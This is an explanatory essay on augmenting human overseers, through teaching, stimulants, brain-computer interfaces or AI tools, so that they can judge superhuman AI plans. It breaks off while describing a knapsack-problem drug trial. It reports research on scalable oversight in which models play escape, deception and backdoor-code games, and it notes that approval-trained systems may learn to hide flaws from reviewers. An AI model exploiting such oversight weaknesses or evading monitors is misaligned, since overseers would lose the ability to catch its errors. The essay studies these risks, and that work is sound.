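# Augmenting human overseers so that they can judge superhuman AI plans

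## What does it mean to augment an overseer instead of teaching one?

Augmenting human overseers is a proposed way to keep people in charge of AI systems that plan better than people do. An overseer is a person who must approve, reject or correct what an AI system proposes or does. Oversight works as long as the overseer can tell a good proposal from a bad one, and some AI safety researchers expect that overseers will eventually be unable to. A superhuman plan is one that no unaided person can judge, because its consequences or reasoning are too hard to work out. The evaluation problem is how to tell good superhuman plans from bad ones before anyone acts on them. One response is to teach overseers the concepts they lack. Augmentation instead raises the overseer's ability to think, either by changing the brain or by joining it to a technology that does part of the thinking.

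### A reform that nobody can follow

In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby imagined a machine that would find a way of organising society so that fewer than 100,000 people were unemployed, violent crimes stayed below ten a week and every family had more than £500 a year. As a test case, suppose that a government gives an AI system the same request with modern figures. The system returns a package of 400 linked changes to taxes, wages, credit and public investment, justified by a model of the economy full of quantities for which economists have no names. The government's economists can read every sentence of the justification but cannot tell whether the conclusion follows. One of them, the overseer, has to approve or reject the package.

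She still has some hope, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but confirming that 83 and 97 do takes a single multiplication. Similarly, if an AI system proposed a new drug on grounds that no pharmacologist could follow, a randomised trial could still show whether patients who took it recovered faster, even if the doctors didn't know why. In both cases the test takes little work compared with the search and gives a result before much is at stake.

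The reform can be tested this way only poorly, if at all. A country has one economy, and a government cannot fully undo a failed reform. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on ways to increase human intelligence, calls such tasks one-shot or few-shot in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). His example is designing a government that will make a country prosper for a century, and he concludes that these tasks demand theoretical understanding because trial and error is too slow or too dangerous. A pilot in one region would help a little, but a region that trades freely with its neighbours behaves differently from a whole country.

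The parts of the package also interact. The overseer could check the 400 measures one by one if they worked independently, but if any two may affect each other, she has 79,800 pairs to consider, and then the triples. Ashby worked out an extreme version of this for the machine doing the search. A problem with 1,000 components and 100 possible settings each has 100 to the power of 1,000 combinations, more than any device could try. If the components are independent, 100,000 trials are enough, and at one trial a second they take a little over a day. A checker has an easier task because she has only one combination to judge, but she too depends on being able to examine its parts separately.

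Ashby's remedy for slow searches was to run the trials in a model. The astronomers Leverrier and Adams found Neptune in a few months with pencil and paper, while a search by telescope might have taken a lifetime. This works when people have good reason to believe that the model matches the world. In the case of the reform, nobody can confirm that the AI system's model does.

The package might also meet all three of the government's conditions and still ruin something nobody thought to write down. And if developers have trained the system on human approval, the flaws that remain in its plans will tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

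### What each response would do for the economist

Teaching gives the overseer new concepts and leaves her mental abilities as they were. In the reform case, someone would define the unnamed quantities for her, work through examples and set exercises, and after a year or two she might follow the argument unaided. There is a reasonable case for optimism about this, because people learn and act in small steps, each building on earlier ones, as Engelbart (1962) observed in *Augmenting Human Intellect*. A person who grew up without cars has all the senses and mental capacities of a driver but cannot drive through traffic, and an organised course of training will teach him to.

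Such a course can fail in two ways. It may take too long, and there are only months if the government wants its reform this year. Or one of its steps may be too hard. If judging the package means keeping thirty interacting quantities in mind at once, an economist may be unable to do it even after learning what all thirty are.

Augmentation mainly addresses the high step. One kind would help the economist hold more in mind or reason faster, so that she could take the step herself. Another kind would hand the step to something else, such as a second AI system that might check the 79,800 pairs and show her the dozen that look dangerous. The philosophers Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, illustrate this distinction with a calculator, which multiplies for its user without making her better at arithmetic. They reserve "enhancement" for interventions that alter a person's functioning, and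 use "intellectual augmentation" for a wider class that includes tools. The difference matters for oversight because an enhanced economist still judges the whole argument, while one with a tool judges a report on part of it. Her verdict can then be no better than the report, so one could object that the trust has only moved from the plan to the tool.

Teaching and augmentation overlap. Engelbart listed training among the four means by which people extend their abilities, along with artifacts, language and methodology, so on his account teaching is a form of augmentation. He also described how a tool can change the way its user thinks. His example was an imaginary typewriter that could copy passages from old drafts at the sweep of a stylus. A writer could use it to write down thoughts in any order, rearrange them easily, and so manage more complicated lines of thought. An overseer's tool might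 have the same effect. Suppose that the second AI system draws the economy as a landscape in which stable arrangements appear as valleys. After some months the economist may think about stability in terms of valleys even when she isn't using the tool, and by then she will have learned a concept from it.

A rough way to tell teaching from augmentation is to take the tool away and see what the overseer can still judge. Any ability she keeps is one she has learned. The test fails for augmentations that aren't tools. A drug that sharpens attention wears off, even though the attention was her own while it lasted, and a genetic change can't be removed.

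### Ashby, Licklider and Engelbart

The idea of amplifying thought is older than the study of AI safety, and Ashby, who named it, did not want to improve people. He saw few IQ scores above 150 and none above 200, and decided that the intellect has limits as firm as those of muscle. The Romans could not have gained the power of Watt's steam engine by breeding stronger slaves, and in the same spirit Ashby wanted a machine that would take in a little intelligence and give out a lot. He thought intelligence comes down to selection, because a child's doodles or a noisy vacuum tube will generate ideas without end and the skill lies in throwing out the wrong ones. He then showed that selection can run in two stages. A man who hesitates between two plumbers makes a one-bit choice, and his secretary, who looks up the chosen plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, makes a choice of 15.6 bits.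 In Ashby's amplifier, people choose the conditions they want and build a device that keeps disturbing the economy at random until those conditions hold and go on holding. Krippendorff, in *Intelligence Amplification*, adds that the designer need not know the range of alternatives among which the device chooses. People in Ashby's scheme therefore never judge a plan. They check only whether the conditions they chose hold, which is a sound answer to the evaluation problem only where bad trials do little damage.

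In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) reported tracking his working hours in 1957 and finding that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by hunting for data, calculating and plotting. (He was the only subject, and he called the sample inadequate.) He wanted computers to take over that work and to find flaws in the user's reasoning, while people set the goals and performed the evaluations. He also conceded that machines would probably outdo the brain eventually, after an interim that might last ten years or five hundred. His division of labour would then face the evaluation problem, because people would have to judge the work of machines that outdo them. Engelbart, an American engineer, treated a person and the tools, language and methods in which that person has trained as a single system. He wrote that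 this system becomes more intelligent while the person's native intelligence stays the same. He thought it unlikely that intelligence was what limited anyone's effectiveness. People who now propose to change brains or genomes believe that intelligence is the limit, at least on the problems that worry them most.

### Four routes to a better overseer

Drugs and brain stimulation are the most modest proposals and the easiest to try, because they act on the existing adult brain. The economist takes a stimulant before she opens the annexes, or wears a device that passes a weak current through her scalp.

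Advocates of genetic engineering and brain emulation aim for far more. They want human intelligence amplification, meaning large and lasting increases in people's own ability to solve problems. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen (2024) sets the target at seven standard deviations above the mean, where one standard deviation is 15 IQ points. He estimates that about one person in a trillion would reach that level without help. The methods he surveys include editing genes in adult brains, producing embryos with chosen genomes, and emulation, which would reproduce the workings of a human brain on a computer. He is a committed advocate describing possibilities, and he labels the numbers in his summary table as made up. He favours the embryo route, but *SFF's HSEE grant round human intelligence amplification*, a call for projects in the field, acknowledges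 that this approach can benefit only future children, so it would not help the economist now at work.

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that links the brain to a computer. It records brain activity (read access), stimulates the brain to change that activity (write access), or does both. Some devices sit on the scalp. Others need electrodes inside the skull, which give finer readings but carry risks of infection and bleeding.

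In AI-integrated cognition, the last route, a person relies on an AI system for some steps of thinking, whether occasionally or continuously, without any direct intervention on the brain. Erler and Müller describe two designs from the literature on moral decisions that would also suit an overseer. In one, an AI advisor monitors its user's physiology and surroundings and warns her of likely bias. It would tell the economist, for example, that she was too tired to sign anything. In the other, which is closer to teaching, the system asks Socratic questions that press the user to think her position through.

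Some BCI proposals would not augment anybody. The philosopher Robert Long, adapting an unpublished draft by Borg and Sandberg, sorts the ways BCIs might matter for AI into enhancement, merge and alignment aid. Enhancement means making people more capable, for instance through new senses or better cognition. Merge means joining people and AI systems, an idea that Sam Altman and Elon Musk have both promoted and that Musk's company Neuralink gives as its reason for existing. Enhancement and merge would both need BCIs that can write to the brain as well as read from it, and probably breakthroughs in implants.

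Alignment aid is a more modest idea that might need only read access. Alignment means making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and much of it involves training them on human behaviour and judgements. Brain recordings would add to that data. A developer could train a system to imitate both what people write and some of the neural activity behind it. Once another model had learned to translate neural signals into sentiments, the developer could also replace yes-or-no approval with a richer signal. In the reform case, the recording might show that the economist grew uneasy at page 300, but it could not show a flaw she had failed to notice. Alignment aid may therefore improve the AI system's training without making the overseer any better at judging the package.

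### Judge or researcher

Proposals for augmentation also conflate two different jobs. An augmented judge reads an AI system's plans as they arrive and approves or rejects each one. An augmented researcher solves alignment, so that people can trust the plans without understanding them. If the researcher succeeds, the economist who signs the reform doesn't need to be augmented. She can sign because she has good grounds to believe that the system pursued what the government asked for and would have reported any harm it foresaw.

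Benson-Tilsen focuses on the researcher. He credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, with the hope that much more intelligent people could solve alignment, provided that somebody first delays artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals people at most intellectual work. Benson-Tilsen argues that AGI is a one-shot problem, since a first failure would kill everyone. He adds that one-shot problems require ideas in advance of experience, that nobody yet has the right ideas, and that finding them takes brainpower. His argument depends mostly on the first claim, because a reader who thinks developers can learn from small failures along the way will see less need for people of unprecedented ability.

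He also offers a shorter argument, which he says is not really a proof. Hardly anyone thinks a less intelligent humanity would be safer, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the best one, so more intelligence probably helps. The argument doesn't show how much it would help. He accepts as valid the objection that many of the extra bright people would go and build AGI. He answers that a society that steers its talent into dangerous work has a deep problem, and that solving it will take more brainpower. That may be true, but it doesn't show whether the people solving that problem would finish before the people building AGI.

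Researchers and judges face different demands. A handful of researchers could be enough, they could take decades if someone held AGI back for that long, and they might present their result as an argument that less gifted colleagues could examine at their own pace. Judges have to be available whenever plans arrive and decide before a deadline. Nobody else can easily check their verdicts, because other people cannot follow the plans. But a judge only has to check a plan, so she may not need to be as capable as the system that devised it. Her detection rate, the share of flawed plans she rejects, would measure her performance.

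We can therefore learn little about one job from evidence about the other. A stimulant that kept the economist attentive through nine hours of annexes might raise her detection rate but contribute nothing to alignment theory. A child born next year with a chosen genome might become a great theorist, but would be born too late to help a government that needs a signature this spring.

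## How much better would an overseer have to become?

People who want to augment overseers seldom say how large an improvement they need, and their arguments imply two different answers. Some assume that the overseer must keep pace with the AI systems she judges, which means improving for as long as they do. Others think she only has to cross a threshold beyond which she reliably knows whether she has understood something, and a single large improvement could be enough for that.

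### Keeping pace with the AI

If a brain-computer interface made people twice as good at supervising AI systems, the advantage would vanish as soon as the systems became twice as capable. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, by niplav, supports this constant-factor objection by comparing implants with keyboards. A person who types can probably do everything that a person with an implant could do, such as giving feedback or inspecting a neural network, only more slowly. niplav claims no expertise in neuroscience or alignment, but the objection doesn't depend much on either. It applies to any augmentation that gives a fixed gain, including a drug or a chosen genome.

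How much the objection matters depends on how long AI takes to become twice as capable. The best-known measure is the task-completion time horizon published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that an AI agent completes with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, managed software tasks of about 4 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, managed about 12 hours. That is a 180-fold rise, or about seven and a half doublings in 35 months. METR (2026) puts the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023 and about 196 days over its full series.

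Suppose AI task length doubles every four months. The economist with the 400-measure reform can check any work that would take an expert up to 16 hours, and the AI system produces work of that length. Four months later its work would take an expert 32 hours, and she can no longer check it. If a drug or an implant had doubled the length of work she can check, she would be level with the system at that point but fall behind immediately afterwards, so a twofold gain offsets four months of AI progress. In general, the time she gains is the doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of her improvement. A fourfold gain would offset eight months, an eightfold gain twelve, and a hundredfold gain only about 27. A drug that made her 10 per cent better would offset a little over two weeks.

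The economist may get even less time than this. METR spent August to October 2026 examining internal data at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research. The estimate is based on an index of benchmark scores and does not directly measure time horizons. If the growth of time horizons sped up equally, they would double every two months, and a twofold gain for her would offset only two months of AI progress.

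There are reasons to doubt that figure. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and METR warned that its index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. The acceleration is also hard to see in released models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone who looked only at those models could argue that the pace had barely changed apart from one jump, though he thinks the unreleased models make that view untenable. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites data on work inside OpenAI that point nearly the other way. The length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete at 80 per cent reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. If Naam is right, the overseer has more time than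 the four-month figure implies, at least for the messy kind of work that governments do.

The calculation also assumes that work gets harder to check in proportion to the time an expert would take to produce it, which is false for many of the tasks METR uses. Lee describes these tasks as self-contained and easy to verify. An automatic test can check 12 hours of programming about as quickly as 4 minutes of it, so an overseer with such a test can keep up as tasks get longer. The tax reform may instead get harder to check faster than it gets longer, because a package of 800 measures would have about four times as many pairs that might interact as a package of 400. If the effort of checking grows with the square of a plan's length, an overseer who can manage twice the effort can handle a plan only 1.4 times as long, which offsets two months of AI progress. If the effort grows with the square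 root of the length, the same gain offsets eight months.

Researchers have done little to find out which of these cases is typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checks on whether people still understand what AI systems do in research, and its authors know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output.

The objection would not apply to an augmentation that improved as quickly as AI. The only candidate is AI-integrated cognition, whose tools would improve with each new model although the person using them would not. niplav points out that the AI limits what the pair can do while it is weaker than people at most parts of a task, and that afterwards the person is the limit. She thinks more slowly, and the AI has to translate its increasingly unfamiliar abstractions into concepts she knows. Teams without a human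 member may then outperform hers, and a government or company that wants results will be tempted to remove her.

### The odds of catching a flaw

So far the economist has either been able to check a plan or not. In practice she would catch some flaws and miss others. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a contest between two players of unequal strength, which makes it possible to calculate her chances. One player, the Guard, tries to keep control. The other, the Houdini, tries to escape it. Each has an Elo score, a rating invented for chess, and the Guard's probability of winning depends only on the difference between the two:

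p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

where G is the Guard's score and H is the Houdini's.

The formula gives a 10 per cent chance of winning when the power of ten equals 9, so an overseer who wins 10 per cent of her contests is 400 × log₁₀(9), or about 382, points behind. She would have to gain 382 points to win half the time and another 382 to win 90 per cent. Winning 99 per cent would take a total gain of about 1,180 points.

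Succeeding half the time is a poor record if the mistakes are permanent. Engels and colleagues note that where a single failure would end human control, the chance of keeping control shrinks with every round. Suppose a government receives one ruinous AI plan a month. An overseer who catches 90 per cent of them has a less than even chance of getting through seven months without approving one. At 99 per cent, her chance would stay above even for nearly six years.

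Engels and colleagues propose a rule for converting points of general ability into points in a contest. Below some minimum of general ability, a player cannot play at all, and small improvements bring no benefit. Above it, contest scores rise in a straight line until the player plays perfectly, and then they stop rising. They tested the rule on a game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player can guarantee a win by landing on 1, 6, 11 and 16. Weak language models failed to find this strategy, stronger ones played better, and extra intelligence made no difference once models had found it.

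They then had 14 language models play four games that resemble oversight more closely.

| Game | What the overseer does | Effect of general ability on the overseer | Effect on the AI it oversees | Success rate at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers identify a hidden killer by discussion and vote | Rises steeply | Rises less steeply | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
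| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for a hidden malicious change in a program | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI escaping from a fictional company | Rises | Flat | 9.4% |

The success rates are for nested oversight, in which a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, and every step has to succeed. All four rates are low. Debate looks better than the rest only because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Augmenting the human at the bottom would narrow the gap in ability that the chain has to cover.

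The middle columns matter more for the constant-factor objection. If each point of general ability is worth *h* contest points to the AI and *g* to the overseer, then when the AI gains 100 points of general ability, she must gain 100 × *h*/*g* to hold her position. When the two rates are equal, she has to match the AI point for point, which is the situation niplav describes. When *h* is zero, as in Debate and Wargames, she keeps the full benefit of her augmentation however much the AI improves. In Backdoor Code, she would have to improve much faster than the AI, and a general gain in intelligence would be a very inefficient way to catch malicious code. The same augmentation could therefore be enough for years in one kind of oversight and for only weeks in another.

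These results have large caveats. AI systems played every part, so nobody knows how many points a human economist has or how many a stimulant would add. The models' scores on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking that the study used to measure general ability, ranged from 1,103 to 1,377. That range covers 274 points, so the figures for a 400-point gap are extrapolations. The researchers also told the models to deceive, and a model role-playing an escape may not show what a more capable one could do if it wanted to escape. The line in Backdoor Code is steep because smarter models wrote more backdoors that worked. The working ones were no harder to spot.

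### Knowing when you don't know

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people would have to reach the level where believing you have solved the alignment problem is strong evidence that you have. They think people are not there yet. By comparison, someone who knows how to turn lead into gold, by knocking neutrons and protons out of lead nuclei, is in a different state of mind from someone who has had a mystical insight about it. In principle people should be able to feel the difference, but alchemists reliably could not. Scientists since then have clung to favourite theories until experiments refuted them several times. The world can usually recover from such mistakes, but Yudkowsky and Soares, like Benson-Tilsen, think that superintelligence allows no second try.

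Supporters of augmentation take hope from Einstein, who worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before satellite clocks showed its effects. People augmented "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. They would still make plenty of mistakes, but they would be well calibrated even in a new field, neither systematically too confident nor too cautious. When they were 90 per cent sure of something, they would be right nine times out of ten.

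There is little direct evidence that people become well calibrated once they reach some level of intelligence. Einstein is a single case, chosen in hindsight, and he spent much of his last three decades on a unified theory that never worked. Isaac Newton, whom few people would rank below him, devoted years to alchemy. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that this is why they ask for people a step or two beyond Einstein and Newton, but nobody has ever met such people, so the claim is still an extrapolation. They word it cautiously themselves, using "might" in most of the important places.

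The counting game offers firmer support for the narrower claim that some tasks have a ceiling, and anyone who reaches it does as well as a superintelligence would. In a formal proof, for example, each line follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a simple program can check the proof even if it was very hard to find. An overseer who could follow the hardest step in a plan's justification, and had time for all the others, would gain nothing from being smarter. There also seems to be a floor, a level of ability below which assistance isn't enough. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith doubts that AI assistance could enable average online crowd workers to evaluate new research in string theory. Even a small augmentation would make a large difference if it lifted someone above that floor.

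But these floors and ceilings depend on the task. A researcher trying to solve alignment has one task, which may be very hard but doesn't get harder while she works on it. The economist gets a new package every year from a better system, and its hardest step may be harder each time, so she could meet the threshold for this year's reform and fall short of it for the next.

Calibration would still help her, because she could reject whatever she had not understood. Suppose that 100 packages reach her over her career, that 20 of them are flawed, and that she can follow 30. If the flaws are evenly spread, she finds 6 flawed packages among those 30 and approves the other 24. She rejects the remaining 70 because she cannot follow them, including the other 14 flawed ones. Her detection rate is 100 per cent, but she also blocks 56 sound reforms. If a rival country accepts such reforms, pressure on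 her to approve more will grow.

An overseer without any augmentation could try to apply the same rule today, but she would misjudge which packages she had understood, as the alchemists did. She would also face a problem the alchemists did not, because an AI system trained on human approval has learned what makes people feel that they have understood. Someone who had become well calibrated by doing physics might lose that calibration when the evidence came from a system that routinely produces convincing explanations. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim otherwise, since they have researchers in mind rather than judges.

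### Stopping first

Yudkowsky and Soares say AI development has to stop before their proposal can work. They think augmented researchers could not win a race, because even if AI systems below the human level helped to produce people well past Einstein, those people would need years or decades, and there would have to be many of them. Yudkowsky and Soares want the companies building frontier AI shut down, and they regard augmentation as the most promising of several things to try afterwards. Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025) also describes the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both men work, as a global pause followed by enhanced people working out alignment.

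If the halt were complete, nobody would send the economist superhuman plans, and she would not need augmentation. If governments instead froze AI at its current level and kept using the systems they had, an overseer who now caught 10 per cent of the flaws would still have 382 points to make up, but the system would not improve in the meantime. Once she had caught up, she would stay level with it without further augmentation. Such a freeze is the most favourable scenario for augmenting judges, but it depends on every country with a capable system keeping to it.

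Unless AI development is halted, people will have to improve before they lose control of AI. In *We have to Upgrade*, a 2023 post, the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb wrote that he thought AGI was inevitable, that people as they are would lose control of it soon afterwards, and that even an obedient AI would be a disaster in the hands of the worst people. He concluded that humans must become superintelligent themselves, probably through brain-computer interfaces. He guessed that this upgrade would take about 15 years, while people would keep control for only about six, with three or four years until AGI and two or three more after it. On those estimates, people would lose control around 2029 and the upgrade would arrive around 2038. McCaleb warned that both estimates had wide error bars, and he wanted to speed up the upgrade and delay the loss of control.

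Several readers thought he was too optimistic about the science. One gave the 15-year estimate almost no chance, because nobody knows how to raise average human intelligence significantly. This reader argued that even if a method already worked in chimpanzees, adapting it and testing it in people could take the whole 15 years. Another, who had begun a doctorate in neuroscience to work on enhancement, had come to think that substantial gains were 50 to 75 years away. He wanted to delay AI by about 20 years and expected that a given effort would lengthen the delay more than it would shorten the research. If these individual guesses are anywhere near right, slowing AI would matter more than any improvement in the implants.

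Carl Shulman (2023), in *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'*, wrote that available enhancements would not let people keep up with AGI for "more than a few weeks or months", because AI research would keep improving the AI while the brain stayed the same. He argued that a person closely joined to such a system would soon contribute so little that the pair would in effect be an AI. Shulman gave no calculation, but his estimate fits the arithmetic above, since a twofold gain lasts two months if AI capability doubles every two months.

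He did see one use for enhancement, which was to help people make better early decisions, such as how to align the first AGI. For the economist's government, the early decisions would include whether to accept plans of this kind at all, which system to use, and what evidence it must supply with each proposal. Officials would make those decisions while the systems were still close to human level, and every later overseer would have to work within them. An advantage of a few months could therefore matter a great deal. But the augmentation would have to exist by then, and Shulman doubted that it would. Much of the variation in human ability arises during early brain development, which makes large gains in adults difficult. Genetic engineering would take decades to have an effect. He was more hopeful about whole brain emulation, which an early AGI might help to develop.

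Carlsmith reaches a similar position by different reasoning. He uses the phrase "enhanced human labor" for work of much higher quality than people can do now, whether it comes from emulations, implants or biological changes. He is drawn to it because such workers would probably start with human motives, although he warns against assuming that this would make them safe. He treats it as a fallback in case neither unaided people nor AI systems as good as the best human experts can solve alignment. Anyone who then relies on it has to explain why somewhat better humans would succeed where vast numbers of fast, expert-level AI systems had failed. One explanation would be that the ability required is just above that of the best scientists, so on this point the fallback depends on Yudkowsky and Soares's argument being right.

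Carlsmith's main doubt is whether there will be enough time. Biological enhancement would take a long time to develop, and enhanced people would still think at the speed of brains and could not be copied. Developing it in time would require a long global pause, which he fears the world won't manage. Emulation is the only form of enhancement he knows of that avoids the limits of biology, and he expects that even it would require significant restraint from AI developers. He considers it "unwise to bank on" either a pause or emulation, and would rather put most effort into getting AI systems to do alignment research safely.

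That choice still requires an overseer, because someone has to evaluate the research. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic where experiments or formal methods can check a result, and less so for conceptual work, where people can only think it over. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are more worried, and argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research contains many tasks without clear criteria, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Automating it could therefore produce safety assessments that are convincing and badly wrong, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the work. The people who will have to catch those errors are already adults, and many are already doing the job, so any augmentation meant to help them must work on adult brains and be available soon.

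## Do drugs and brain stimulation improve judgement?

Stimulant drugs work on adult brains and are available now. Doctors have prescribed them for decades, and healthy students and office workers take them as "smart drugs", or nootropics, in the hope of thinking better. The evidence suggests that a stimulant would help the economist most if she had slept badly, and that it might also make her more confident in a wrong verdict.

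### Waking a tired brain

Nerve cells signal to each other by releasing chemicals, then pump much of what they released back in. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, blocks the pump for dopamine and, more weakly, the pump for norepinephrine, so both chemicals stay active for longer. Dopamine affects how rewarding a task seems, and norepinephrine affects alertness. Dextroamphetamine does the same and also makes cells release more dopamine, as Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) explain in *Not so smart?*. Modafinil, which doctors prescribe for the sleep disorder narcolepsy, blocks the dopamine pump only weakly. It also affects several other signalling chemicals, and researchers are unsure which of these changes matters. Caffeine blocks the receptors for adenosine, a substance that builds up during waking hours and makes people sleepy.

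All four drugs make people more wakeful, so a tired person stands to gain more from them than a rested one. Kay, Wheelock and colleagues (2025), in *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks*, compared brain scans of 337 children who had taken a prescription stimulant that morning with scans of more than 5,000 who had not. The two groups differed in regions linked to wakefulness and in networks that process rewards, but not significantly in the networks that direct attention. The pattern in the children who had taken a stimulant closely resembled that of children who slept longer.

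The children's test results were consistent with this. Children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) did better if they took a stimulant. Children who slept too little but took a stimulant had school grades as good as those of well-rested children. Children who slept enough and did not have ADHD reacted about 100 milliseconds faster with a stimulant, but their grades and scores were no better. The study did not assign the drugs at random, and parents reported the children's sleep and grades, so other differences between families could explain part of these results. The researchers also scanned five healthy adults on and off methylphenidate and saw similar changes in the brain, but that small trial did not show whether the adults thought better.

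If the economist starts reading the annexes after four hours' sleep, a stimulant might restore much of the judgement she lost, so she would judge roughly as well as she does on a good day. But a superhuman plan would be beyond her even then. She needs to judge better than she does at her best, so the relevant trials are those on rested, healthy adults.

### The size of the gain in rested adults

*Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* (2018) reports that journalists have called these drugs "brain steroids", and describes a stark gap between such expectations and the measured effects. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies that compared a single dose with a placebo in people who were not short of sleep. It expressed each result as a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between the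 drug and placebo averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Drug | Studies | Average gain (SD) | 95% confidence interval | Same gain on an IQ-type scale | Skills with significant gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.21 | about 2 points | Updating working memory (0.28) |
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.32 | about 3 points | Recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42), inhibitory control (0.27) |
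| Dextroamphetamine | 10 | 0.21 | −0.06 to 0.47 | about 3 points, possibly none | None |

A gain of 0.21 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a group to about the 58th percentile. The column of points only illustrates the size of the gain, because a gain on one task is not a gain in IQ. An IQ score summarises performance on many kinds of problem, and methylphenidate had no measurable effect on several of the skills that Roberts and colleagues examined, such as switching between tasks. Measuring gains in standard deviations may also make the drugs look more effective than they are. Most of the volunteers were in their twenties, and if they were more alike than the general population, their standard deviation was smaller and the same improvement was a larger fraction of it.

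The true averages may be lower still, because Roberts and colleagues could not extract data from 22 published papers, many of which reported no effect. They were less careful in saying that dextroamphetamine produces no improvement. Its average gain equals that of methylphenidate, but the results vary so widely that the real effect could be zero or moderate. *Enhancement stimulants*, by Ilieva and Farah, reports a placebo-controlled trial of Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts, that found no effect on any of its many measures of memory, executive function and creativity. The trial was large enough to detect medium effects but could have missed small ones.

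The modafinil figure has held up better. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019) pooled 19 trials and estimated the effect at 0.10, with no significant difference between 100 and 200 milligrams. There is less evidence about other nootropics. Roberts and colleagues wanted to include piracetam and its relatives but found only one eligible study. *Benefits and Harms of 'Smart Drugs' (Nootropics) in Healthy Individuals* concludes that any improvement in healthy people is uncertain and temporary.

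Most of these trials used simple tests, but judging a tax reform is complex, and that difference may matter. Battleday and Brem (2015), in *Modafinil for cognitive neuroenhancement in healthy non-sleep-deprived subjects*, found that only half of the studies using basic tests showed better attention or learning, and a few showed worse creative thinking. On more complex tests, modafinil consistently improved attention, learning and executive function. This is the most encouraging finding for overseers, although the review did not pool the results into an average effect. The evidence on planning is less encouraging. Marraccini and colleagues (2016), in *Neurocognitive enhancement or impairment?*, found that stimulants improved accuracy on tests of processing speed by 0.28 standard deviations but did not change the speed or accuracy of planning or the quality of decisions, though few studies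 had measured those outcomes.

An exam is closer to an overseer's work, which also requires absorbing unfamiliar material and drawing inferences from it. Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025), in *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, had 75 students study four short texts, on subjects such as Norse settlements and U-boat warfare, and examined them the next day. One group took 20 milligrams of methylphenidate before studying, another took it before the exam, and a third took only placebos. The groups averaged 39.4, 40.9 and 37.8 out of 72 respectively, differences small enough to be due to chance. On the multiple-choice questions that required inference, neither drug group did better than the placebo group.

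The trial's title claims too much, however. With about 25 students per group, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, roughly four times the average effect of methylphenidate in the pooled studies. The students who took the drug before the exam scored about a third of a standard deviation above the placebo group. That may be luck, but the trial rules out only a large benefit, not a small one.

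### Forty people and a knapsack

Bowman and colleagues tested the drugs on the knapsack problem, which resembles the economist's problem more closely. Each item has a weight and a value, and a person must find the most valuable selection that fits within a bag's weight limit. Twelve items allow 4,096 selections, and each further item doubles the number. She can't judge an item on its own, because whether it belongs in the bag depends on what else is there, just as the effect of one tax measure may depend on the other 399.

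One simple method is to pack the items in order of value per unit of weight until the bag is full. This gives the best selection only some of the time. The researchers rated each problem's difficulty by how many items a person had to choose correctly before the simple method would complete the best selection, and their problems ranged from 0 to 4.

The forty volunteers were between 18 and 35, and none had ever taken psychotropic medication. Over four sessions at least a week apart, each volunteer took four identical-looking capsules, one per session and in varying orders: 200 milligrams of modafinil, 30 of methylphenidate, 15 of dextroamphetamine, and a placebo. These doses are at the high end of medical practice. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which capsule was which. Ninety minutes after taking the capsule, the volunteers worked on eight problems with 10 or 12 items.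 They attempted each problem twice, with four minutes per attempt. The screen showed the total weights and values but not whether the answers were right.

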